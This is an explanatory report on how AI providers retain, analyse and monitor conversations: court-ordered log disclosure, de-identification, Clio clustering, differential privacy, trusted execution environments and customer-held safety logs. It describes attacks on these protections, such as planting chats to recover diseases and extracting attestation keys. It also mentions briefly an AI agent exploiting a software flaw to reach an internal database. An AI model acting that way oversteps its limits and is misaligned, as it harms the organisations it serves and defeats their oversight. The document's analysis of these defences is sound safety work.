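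They then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI offered to search it for relevant conversations. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their works, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She reasoned that conversations without copied articles were also relevant because they bore on OpenAI's defences.

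OpenAI objected that removing names, contact details and numbers would still leave private matters in the text, such as a user's finances, immigration status or trading strategy. The users were not part of the lawsuit and had no chance to object. Wang answered that a protective order and the removal of identifying details were enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company has since complied.

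In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reported that by September OpenAI had counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations. That is about one per 830,000 conversations. OpenAI benefits from a low count, and this one would leave out close paraphrases, but the court had required it to disclose millions of unrelated conversations to find the few relevant ones.

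The dispute did not concern misuse or safety. A provider's promise to use data only for safety binds the provider but not a court, so a hospital or law firm that accepts a 30-day log for safety monitoring also accepts that the log may be kept much longer and may become evidence in a lawsuit between other parties.

In September 2025 the same judge refused OpenAI's request for the Times's logs of its own AI tool because they were neither relevant nor proportionate to the needs of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025). The Times could argue against the request because it held the logs and was a party to the case, whereas OpenAI's users had to rely on OpenAI to argue for them. This is a practical reason for a bank to hold its own logs. An opponent would normally have to ask the bank for them, and the bank could then claim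 privilege or object that the request was too broad.

Zero data retention (ZDR) offers stronger protection, because nobody can produce a conversation that no longer exists. But ZDR has exceptions, and a conversation that Anthropic keeps because a classifier flagged it is as open to a court's demand as any other document. A future court might also try to make a provider start recording. The 2025 order concerned log data that OpenAI was already creating and then deleting, and US discovery rules generally require parties to hand over existing documents, not to create new ones. No ruling in the case tested whether a judge could suspend ZDR itself.

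### When nobody has the record

Deleting conversations can also harm people. If a broker's chatbot gives a customer bad advice and neither the broker nor the AI provider keeps the conversation, the customer may have only her memory to rely on. Regulators investigating similar complaints couldn't tell whether the chatbot made the same mistake each time. Missing records can also hurt an innocent firm, because it can't prove that its chatbot gave the right warning.

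*The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. A federal judge held that her side had to disclose the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record. A firm that relies on a provider's zero data retention (ZDR) service therefore needs its own log of any prompts that shape evidence.

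Once a company expects a lawsuit, US law also requires it to preserve relevant material. Under the federal civil rules, a judge can order remedies if a party loses electronic information by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the judge can tell the jury to assume the lost information was unfavourable to that party. An ordinary ZDR contract signed years earlier is unlikely to show that intent, but a company that expects a dispute over its AI tool should start saving the conversations itself.

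In most of these cases the customer's own records would be enough, so the provider need not store anything. That solution fails when the provider itself is accused of wrongdoing. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a Daily News lawyer, quoted in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), called "hiding and destroying evidence". OpenAI replied in August that the request rested on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Whoever is right, a provider that deletes every conversation also deletes evidence of its own model's faults.

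Relying on users to keep their own logs also fails when the user is the wrongdoer, since a person planning violence won't keep a log for the victims. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed five students and an education assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the attacker for violent content in June 2025, but a second account stayed active, according to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026). The victims' families and the provincial government have sued OpenAI for negligence, and the attacker's conversations are central evidence of what the company could have known.

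This is a strong argument for keeping conversations that a provider has already judged dangerous, but a weaker one for keeping everyone's conversations for 30 days. OpenAI banned the first account eight months before the shooting, so a 30-day log would have held nothing from that account by February unless the company had saved those conversations separately. The attacker was also using a consumer service, which ZDR agreements with hospitals, banks and law firms do not affect.

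## Analysing conversations without people reading them

Hospitals, banks and law firms often object less to the storage of conversations than to strangers reading them. Several techniques let a provider analyse conversations while its staff read little or none of the text. Some can show only that a kind of misuse is growing, while others can identify the account responsible.

### Removing identifiers before storage

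The simplest technique is to replace names, addresses, account numbers and similar details with labels before anyone stores the text. If the hospital's own software does this before sending a note, the hospital has to trust only that software. If the provider does it, the provider receives the full text first, and the hospital must trust it to discard the original.

In April OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model for this task that can run on a laptop. It assigns each token to one of eight categories, such as person, phone number or secret (a password or API key), or to none. In later outside tests, Uppala (2026, *OpenAI Privacy Filter*) ran the model on 32 datasets, and Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026, *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*) compared it with other tools on real hospital notes.

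| Text | Identifying text that Privacy Filter missed | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic benchmark in six languages | 2% | OpenAI |
| Synthetic medical and legal questions | 20.5% | OpenAI |
| Synthetic identifiers with no words around them | 42% | OpenAI |
| English financial documents | 51% | Uppala |
| Real Dutch hospital notes | 28% | Hellemans and colleagues |

The testers counted misses in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the 2% figure is clearly a poor guide to how the filter performs on professional documents. The filter depends heavily on nearby words. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came first, but only 32% when the number stood alone, as it might in a doctor's shorthand. Results for other alphabets conflict. Uppala's scores for names in Farsi and Ukrainian were close to zero, but OpenAI reported that the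 filter found 86% of identifiers in Arabic and 89% in Russian. Uppala took the names from general text, which the filter was not designed for, so OpenAI's test is probably closer to what a hospital would see.

Training on local notes helps a great deal. Hellemans and colleagues trained a small model on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital. It found 98.9% of the identifying text in 300 other notes from the same hospital, about as much as each of two human annotators found. It found only 87.0% in notes from a general practice, so a hospital group would have to test such a model at every site.

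Even a model that finds 98.9% of identifiers leaves many behind. The 300 hospital notes contained about 14 identifiers each, so a hospital that sends 2,000 similar notes a day would send about 28,500. If the miss rates apply evenly, the locally trained model would leave about 310 of them in the text each day, and Privacy Filter about 7,900.

A conversation can also identify its author after every name is removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous text, and it identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a provider that holds earlier conversations from known users could match anonymous conversations to them. At least one conversation was correctly matched for 50–75% of coding users and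 up to 10% of general chat users. Up to 10% of people who were not among the known users were wrongly matched to someone who was. The coding group had only about 30 people, but a bank's programmers are probably easier to recognise than casual users because they keep returning to the same projects.

This technique is useful for misuse detection because it keeps most of the text. A provider can run a new classifier on that text later and, if it keeps the account label, act against the account. However, the filter may delete evidence, because it removes details such as passwords and private IP addresses, which an investigator would need to recognise stolen credentials or warn a victim.

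### Summarising and grouping conversations

A provider can also have a model write a one-sentence description of each conversation, then study the descriptions. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

Clio first uses a small model to answer fixed questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. It converts the answers into embeddings, groups similar ones into clusters, and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model writes a title and short summary for each remaining cluster, and a language model acting as an auditor removes clusters whose summaries still contain private information. Analysts receive only the titles, summaries and counts. In 2024 the process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

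Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it placed 94% in the right category. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, partly because Claude was evasive about the material. To test privacy, they ran the auditor on 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the one-sentence descriptions and none of the final cluster summaries.

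Clio needs the text of conversations when it runs, and Anthropic excluded customers with zero data retention (ZDR) from it. A provider could get around this by writing a description of each conversation while answering the request, then discarding the conversation. But the description can be sensitive too. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) ran Clio's first step on 100 artificial medical chats with the small Claude model that Anthropic had originally used, and 49 of the descriptions still revealed the disease. A provider that stored such descriptions linked to accounts would still be storing health data.

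Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The company found that a badly worded question can lead the system to sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

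The descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm. Anthropic's instructions to the model slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is. A safety team can therefore use the clusters to find out which harms to look for, but needs a separate classifier to count cases.

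### Can an outsider recover one person's data?

Before publishing the results of these studies, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

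Annamalai and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who can add conversations to the data and already knows the target's age, gender and one symptom. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's system, and hid artificial medical chats among 1,000 real conversations. With the most vulnerable models, the attacker could confidently name the disease in 65% of cases. With Claude models the figure was 17%, and nearly all the confident answers were right.

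The attack was less successful on larger datasets. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms recovered 26% of diseases from 1,000 conversations but 2% from 100,000. Anthropic's studies used even more conversations. The company also argues that planting conversations is impractical, because it publishes the period it sampled only afterwards, picks conversations at random and has staff review every cluster. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already send Claude very large numbers of conversations. Anthropic's safeguards probably make a successful attack rare, but a 2% success rate would still matter to the patients affected.

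The auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters in which the attack revealed the disease, which is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on automated checks. It gave more than half of them its top privacy score. Its stated reason was that a summary with an age, a gender and a disease but no name was too general to identify anyone. The same kind of auditor had produced the reassuring result in 2024.

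### Differential privacy

Clio's protection depends on how well its models follow instructions. Differential privacy instead mathematically limits how much the published result can depend on any one record. It adds random noise to the calculation, so that any result is almost as likely with that record in the data as without it.

Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, M the randomised calculation, and S any set of possible results. The calculation is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

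Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability of a result in S with the record included, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the probability without it. The definition also applies with D and D′ swapped. A small ε keeps the two probabilities close. At ε = 0.1, one can exceed the other by at most about 11%, and at ε = 1, by a factor of at most about 2.7. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which gives very little protection. δ is a tiny extra allowance, such as 1 in 100,000.

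Suppose a provider wants to publish how many conversations mentioned a certain drug, and the true number is 120. One conversation changes the count by one. If the provider adds noise that is typically about 1 in size (ε = 1), a reader who sees 121 cannot tell whether a particular patient's conversation is in the total. At ε = 0.1 the noise is typically about 10, which hides the patient better and would make little difference to a true count of 12,000.

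In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) applied differential privacy to chatbot conversations. Their system adds noise when it places the centres of clusters, counts the conversations in each one and chooses keywords. It skips clusters whose noisy count is too small. A language model then writes each summary from the keywords alone. Because it never sees the conversations, it can't quote a patient's conversation even if it ignores its instructions.

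This protection reduced the detail considerably. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified version of Clio run on the same public conversation dataset.

| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics recovered | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest privacy tested | 17 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| Strictest privacy tested | 5 | 8% | About 300 |

Each total is the sum of the noise settings for the separate steps, including the one that builds the list of keywords. Even the strictest setting, ε = 5, allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of about 148. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62–70% of comparisons, although it gave both very low scores for how well they described the original conversations.

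Annamalai and colleagues found that the noise can help against a real attack even when the mathematical guarantee is weak. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of their attack's disease guesses were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%.

Urania's guarantee protects each conversation separately, so a patient who writes to a chatbot every day gets much weaker protection than someone who writes once. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. The guarantee also applies only to the published summaries. The provider still holds the raw conversations, so a court could order it to hand them over.

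In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google later described Urania as a tool for studying text prompts and stressed that the method does not need a model to redact private data perfectly. Few systems offer a comparable guarantee. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, compared five algorithms with strict guarantees and left out most others because they lacked them.

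### A ring of five accounts

Minimum group sizes and noise protect people by hiding anyone unusual, but misuse detection largely depends on finding unusual people. Suppose five accounts work together on an attack against a hospital, and the provider shows its analysts only clusters with at least 1,000 accounts. If the five form their own cluster, the system deletes it before analysts can see it. If their requests resemble ordinary security questions, the system groups them with thousands of students and engineers, and analysts miss them because the cluster's summary describes the majority.

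Lowering the minimum to five accounts would reveal the ring, but also five patients who ask about the same rare disease. The software cannot treat the two groups differently without information about which one is dangerous, which is what the provider wanted to find out.

Setting the minimum size for a reported group in conversations instead of accounts only helps to detect heavy users. For example, a group that copies a model by collecting 10,000 answers through 20 accounts would meet a minimum of 1,000 conversations but not one of 1,000 accounts. Readers can also sometimes identify a group that a report left out for being too small. If a report on 100 conversations rates frustration as low in 70% and medium in 29%, and the only other rating is high, then frustration was high in the remaining conversation.

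Differential privacy, by definition, limits how reliably a system can flag a particular account. Suppose the guarantee covers everything one account does, and the system would raise an alarm about that account 0.1% of the time without its data. Including the data can multiply that rate by at most e^ε, so at ε = 1 the alarm can go off at most about 0.27% of the time, however dangerous the conversations are. To catch 95% of attackers at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the provider would need a factor of 950, or an ε of about 6.9, and innocent users would get the same weak protection. For the five accounts together, the factor at ε = 1 is e^5, or 148, so the chance of an alarm could reach at most about 15%.

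Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes Clio as a system that studies broad patterns and never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. For safety work, however, Tamkin and colleagues report that the company turned off Clio's minimum cluster sizes and auditor, linked the results back to accounts and restricted them to a few authorised staff. It could not use Clio to ban users without these changes.

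In that form, Clio found two large networks of accounts. One produced spam for search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules, and the other used one complex prompt for sexual role-play. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and Anthropic did not close accounts automatically on the basis of a cluster.

Trends can still improve safety without identifying anyone. Anthropic compared clusters with the results of its classifiers and learned that the classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs and discussions of the game Dungeons & Dragons, and often missing translations of sexually explicit text. A provider can correct both kinds of error in its single-request checks, which then apply to every customer, including those with ZDR.

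### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) limits who can see the data during processing, whereas clustering and differential privacy limit what the output can reveal. A TEE is an isolated area of a computer in which the processor encrypts data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only for computation, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. Someone who controls the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read the data.

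A customer also needs to know which program is running inside, which they can check through attestation. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs the fingerprint with a key tied to a secret built into the chip. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. If none of them match, the device sends nothing.

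Meta uses this design to offer AI summaries of WhatsApp messages, which WhatsApp otherwise encrypts so that the company can't read them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the steps. The phone gets an anonymous credential showing that it runs the real WhatsApp, and connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta. The phone then checks the server's fingerprint against a public log, currently kept by Cloudflare, and sends the messages encrypted so that only the chosen TEE can open them. The TEE returns the summary and has no access to the messages after the session.

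The known weaknesses are in the hardware. AMD, whose processors Meta uses, does not promise to stop side-channel attacks, in which an attacker on the same machine infers secrets from, for example, the timing of memory use. The NVIDIA graphics processors that run the models do not encrypt their memory, or the links between them when a task needs several processors. Meta considers these gaps hard to exploit because the connections are very fast and nobody yet sells equipment to intercept the links.

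Researchers have defeated such protections on other parts of a server. In October 2025 an academic team published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to intercept memory traffic and extract the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Someone with those keys could make a fake environment look genuine. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a remote criminal rarely has but the AI provider or its cloud company does. A TEE is supposed to keep those companies out, so the customer still has to trust whoever operates the machines not to tamper with them.

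Attestation also proves only that a particular program is running, so it would still be valid if that program sent every conversation about toxicology to a reviewer. Customers need to read the code, or trust somebody who has, and do so again after each update.

Unlike a system with minimum group sizes, a TEE can hold complete records of each account and still keep them from the provider's staff. Its program could compare an account's requests over a month and release only a single line, such as "account 417, cyberattack, high severity". Meta's version could not do this because it keeps no messages between sessions and cannot link them to accounts. A provider that wanted this monitoring would have to keep data between sessions and label it by account, and each change would give an attacker more to steal.

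Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the abstract for a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that these methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are especially difficult because nobody at the provider can open the conversations. If the program wrongly flags a poison control centre, the centre has to disclose its conversations itself to show that it did nothing wrong.

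### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip. The customer encrypts a conversation, and the provider computes on the encrypted data to produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. A related technique, multi-party computation, splits the data among several computers so that none can read it alone.

Both methods are too slow to run a frontier model. PUMA, a multi-party system published in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 300-token summary of a patient's note would take 25 hours. A hundredfold improvement would reduce this to 15 minutes, which is still far too slow for a doctor, and the best models are much larger.

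Homomorphic encryption is more realistic for narrow calculations. Apple has used it since 2024 for tasks such as matching a landmark in a user's photo against a database. A small misuse check might also be feasible. Even if encryption multiplied the computing needed for every operation by 10,000, Anthropic's activation probe would need less than half as much computing as a small language model running without encryption.

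However, the probe works on numbers that the main model has computed from the text. Unless the main model also runs on encrypted data, the provider has already processed the conversation in readable form, so encrypting the check afterwards adds little protection.

With homomorphic encryption, the customer normally holds the key and decrypts the result, so a thief using the service would be the first to learn that a classifier had flagged him and could choose not to report it. Faster computers won't solve this problem. The provider would need an independent party to hold all or part of the key, and the customer would have to trust that party.

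### Trends and individual accounts

The table assumes that each technique works as intended.

| Technique | What comes out | Whom the customer must trust | Can it reveal trends? | Can it support action against one account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | The conversation with gaps | Whoever runs the filter and whoever can read the result | Yes | Yes, if the account label remains |
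| Clustering with minimum sizes | Summaries and counts | The provider and its models | Yes | No |
| Clustering without minimum sizes | Clusters linked to accounts | The provider's authorised staff | Yes | Yes, after a person investigates |
| Differential privacy | Noisy summaries | The provider, which holds the raw text | Yes, for common topics | No, at any setting that gives strong privacy |
| TEE | Whatever the approved program releases | The chip makers, the machine's operator and whoever checked the program | Yes | Yes |
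| Encrypted computation | An encrypted score | Whoever holds the key | Only with simple calculations | Only if the key holder cooperates |

If a hospital allows its conversations into a system with large minimum sizes or strong differential privacy, it can be fairly confident that the system won't raise an alarm about one of its doctors. But it also shouldn't expect a warning if a thief is using its key. For that, it has to accept a system that tracks individual accounts, such as a monitor inside a TEE or a running count of flags. Most flags are wrong, so someone will still have to look at the conversation before the provider closes an account, and only the hospital's own staff can do that without showing patients' notes to an outsider.

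## Leaving the logs with the customer

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began offering systems in which the customer stores the conversations, the provider's software searches them for misuse, and the customer's staff investigate what it finds. A hospital can then have its traffic checked for use of a stolen key without showing patients' notes to anyone outside the hospital. The two systems differ in how many conversations they store, what the provider learns from a flag, and who can act on it.

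OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19. It began a phased rollout to API customers on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective that describes OpenAI's setup guide. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23. PYMNTS noted that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected stock market listing, which gave it commercial reasons to end the dispute over its 30-day rule.

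### A conversation under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Suppose a bank uses EFS, and one of its engineers asks Claude Fable 5.2 about a weakness in the bank's software. Classifiers score the request while the model works on it, as they do for every customer. Anthropic's system then transfers the prompt and the answer to the bank's own cloud account, for example to Amazon S3. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The bank can encrypt the log with its own key, decide who may open it and record every access.

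Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the bank's most recent conversations. According to Anthropic, they look for signs of serious misuse, including theft of the bank's credentials and attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

If the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report for the customer that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API and load it into the software that gathers alerts from all the bank's systems. An analyst has to open the stored conversation to see what the engineer asked. Keeping the text out of the case is sensible because many more people can usually see a company's security alerts than its engineers'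 conversations.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and the customer has to turn on each one. A hospital that turned on only customer-owned storage would have the log in its own account, but Anthropic's staff might still be able to review it. The hospital needs all three options to get the arrangement that Anthropic advertises.

Who runs the monitoring depends on where the customer buys the model. AWS (2026) says EFS was built in partnership with Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and on Google's managed service, Amazon or Google operates the safeguards, and all the data stays in that company's environment. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic presumably operates them, as it does on its own platform. A hospital choosing between Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS is therefore also choosing which company's software will read its logs.

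The beta does not yet include Microsoft Foundry. In its September announcement, Anthropic also promised support for Claude Code and for Claude Enterprise, which includes the chat product, but Pogorelec lists neither among the beta's platforms. A law firm whose lawyers mostly use the chat product should confirm that EFS covers it.

The beta terms also fix a weakness in the June rule, which barred Anthropic from training new Claude models on the stored data but arguably let the company train safety classifiers on it. Pogorelec reports that under EFS nobody uses the data for either purpose.

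### OpenAI's three arrangements

OpenAI's developer guide describes two arrangements called Private Safety Processing, only one of which leaves the log with the customer. It also describes a third, Safety Retention.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who at OpenAI can read it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | Storage that the customer controls | Automated systems only | The customer sets up the storage and meets further technical requirements |
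| Private Retention with PSP, formerly "Eyes Off" | Encrypted logs that OpenAI manages | Automated systems; staff only if the law requires it | OpenAI makes a model ineligible for the customer's usual arrangement and gives written notice |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI's systems | Automated systems; staff can read flagged content | OpenAI does the same because it needs to investigate or prevent severe risk |

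In ZDR with PSP, OpenAI's system stores a conversation only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft storage, with an expiry date 30 days later. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy. According to Convective, the customer has to make sure its automatic deletion rules don't remove these records early.

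When the automated systems find a pattern, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only a category and a severity, such as "cyberattack, high", which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account.

Storing only some conversations reduces the amount of sensitive text in the log, but the monitor then depends on the classifier and the sampling rule to select the relevant ones. Suppose an attacker sends 40 requests that look harmless. The classifier refers none of them, and the rule samples 1% of traffic. The log has about a 33% chance of containing at least one of the requests and about a 6% chance of containing two or more, the minimum the monitor would need to detect a connection. A classifier would do much better if it referred anything slightly suspicious, which it could do because a referral need not block the user. EFS should be stronger against this kind of attack if it stores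 all of a customer's traffic, as Anthropic's description implies.

In August, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR for frontier models, but it can move a customer to Private Retention just by giving written notice. The promise is therefore weaker for any single customer than it sounds.

It is also unclear who can decrypt the text under Private Retention. In the August preview, OpenAI described storing it on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. The developer guide mentions encryption but no customer keys, and allows human review where the law requires it. If only the customer had a key, OpenAI could not show anyone the readable text, even under a court order. OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper for details, and a hospital's lawyers should settle this point before accepting the arrangement.

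Private Retention also works with fewer features than ZDR. OpenAI lists it for the Chat Completions, Responses and Decisions endpoints, while ZDR also covers others, including image generation, embeddings and live speech.

### The two systems side by side

The table compares EFS with ZDR with PSP, the OpenAI arrangement closest to it.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer, in Amazon or Google storage; Microsoft storage to follow | The customer, in Amazon or Microsoft storage |
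| What the log contains | Prompts and responses in a rolling window | Conversations that a classifier refers or a rule samples, for 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it turns on this option | With customer-managed keys turned on, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record |
| Whose software reads the text | Anthropic's, or Amazon's or Google's on their own services | OpenAI's |
| What the provider learns | Flags go to the customer; the announcement mentions no report to Anthropic | The category and severity of each alert |
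| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may share evidence with OpenAI |
| Who can cut off access | Anthropic, or Amazon on Bedrock | OpenAI |
| Main stated exception | On Bedrock, AWS may keep and review images that may show child sexual abuse | OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse |
| Availability | Public beta for eligible organisations | Phased rollout to eligible API customers |

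Neither system covers everyone. The Next Web pointed out that ChatGPT's consumer plans never had ZDR and do not get PSP. Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies to subscribers without enterprise plans. Even businesses have to apply for EFS, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying does not guarantee access.

### Fable without storage until EFS is ready

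Because EFS was not ready in September, Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on the Fable models in the meantime. The offer now covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not the Mythos models. Anthropic limits it to customers' internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. The usage rules and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer, for example after misuse.

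This offer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for the June rule. The company wrote in the announcement of the offer that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is "not sufficient" to catch the most sophisticated misuse, yet it then let some customers use its most capable public models that way for months. Anthropic probably considers a known bank or hospital a much smaller risk than an unknown account. That is reasonable, but it also suggests that checking who the customer is can replace some of the storage.

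Anthropic's page gives no end date for ZDR, but AWS says eligible Bedrock customers will have it on Fable 5 and 5.1 until December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. A hospital using Fable on Bedrock in early December therefore had less than four weeks to set up its own storage or accept a log held by AWS.

The model accepts the storage mode `none` from accounts with ZDR approval. When AWS removes that mode on January 1, a hospital whose account is still set to `none` should get errors instead of silent storage, because AWS blocks a request when the model requires more storage than the customer allows. The hospital's data would be safe, but its summarising tool could stop working on a public holiday. Anthropic decides which Claude customers qualify for ZDR, even on Bedrock, so the hospital would have to ask Anthropic for more time.

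### Whether "zero retention" is the right name

Anthropic promised in its launch announcement for the Fable 5.1 generation that EFS would give "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", as Willing quoted it. The Stack, a technology news site, more accurately reported that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

The companies' use of "ZDR" is correct in the narrow sense that the provider itself stores no customer content. But "customer-held retention" would describe EFS and PSP better, because both require the customer to save the text and let the provider's software read it. Under ordinary ZDR, the text exists after the reply only if the customer chose to save it.

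If EFS stores all of a hospital's requests for 30 days, the hospital has to protect a new collection of notes and summaries. The hospital already has the notes in its records, so the extra harm from a theft may be small, but a summary of a patient's history is easier for a thief to use than a long chart. A law firm may end up with more new material to protect than a hospital, because its lawyers' prompts often contain ideas they would not otherwise have written down.

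The provider can still reach a log stored with the customer, because its monitoring software needs permission to open the customer's storage and use the customer's key. A criminal who took over that software could use the same permission, perhaps for many customers at once. The customer can limit the damage by revoking the permission, but only after it notices the intrusion. Storing the log with the customer is still safer than keeping it on the provider's servers, because each customer can see in its access records when the software opened a file.

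If a European patient exercises her right to have her data erased, the hospital has to act without undue delay, but OpenAI's setup rules forbid automatic deletion before 30 days. Convective describes this 30-day minimum only for automatic deletion rules, so the hospital should ask whether its staff may delete a single record by hand.

Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research company Gartner, expects designs like PSP to make it easier for banks and health providers to adopt AI, and thinks they may comply with the GDPR and HIPAA, depending on the details, according to the Chinese technology news site CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). She advises checking with lawyers, which is sound because the provider's software still processes personal data each time it reads the log.

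### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the attacker is a thief or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to stop them, but it fails when the attacker runs the organisation. A company set up to write malware could delete the Safety Case it received about its own malware.

OpenAI can partly address this, because it receives the category and severity of every alert and can close the account without reading the logs. Anthropic's announcement does not mention a similar signal. Anthropic may still learn something, since customers can fetch Safety Cases through an API that it presumably runs on its own platform. The classifiers that check single requests also continue to work, and Anthropic keeps their results for ZDR customers. But if Anthropic receives no cross-request alerts, a dishonest EFS customer would face roughly the same controls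 as a dishonest ZDR customer does now.

Anthropic relies mainly on choosing its customers. It designed EFS with more than 100 large organisations and confirms each applicant's eligibility. A malware company would find it hard to pass as a bank, but could more realistically get access through a reseller. The virus-research platform in Anthropic's September threat report kept reaching Claude through partners that offered ZDR. Anthropic now plans to support other companies' products under EFS, for customers that are eligible themselves. If a reseller receives the alerts about its users, it would have to choose between investigating those users and keeping their business.

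A customer could also defeat the monitoring by deleting the log. OpenAI's index should let its software detect a missing record, but Convective describes no penalty. The Stack reported that customers using EFS would store the data under their own retention policies, and Anthropic's announcement sets no minimum period. One day of records reveals far fewer slow campaigns than 30 days, so a customer that kept its log for only a day to save trouble could greatly weaken the monitoring without breaking any published rule.

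Thieves can delete logs too. EFS should work well against a thief who has only the hospital's Claude key, because the key gives no access to the hospital's storage. But a group that took over a victim's cloud systems, as one in Anthropic's threat report did, could have deleted the conversations, the Safety Cases and the record of who deleted them. A copy on the provider's servers would have survived. To get the same protection, the hospital should keep the log in a separate cloud account with different administrators.

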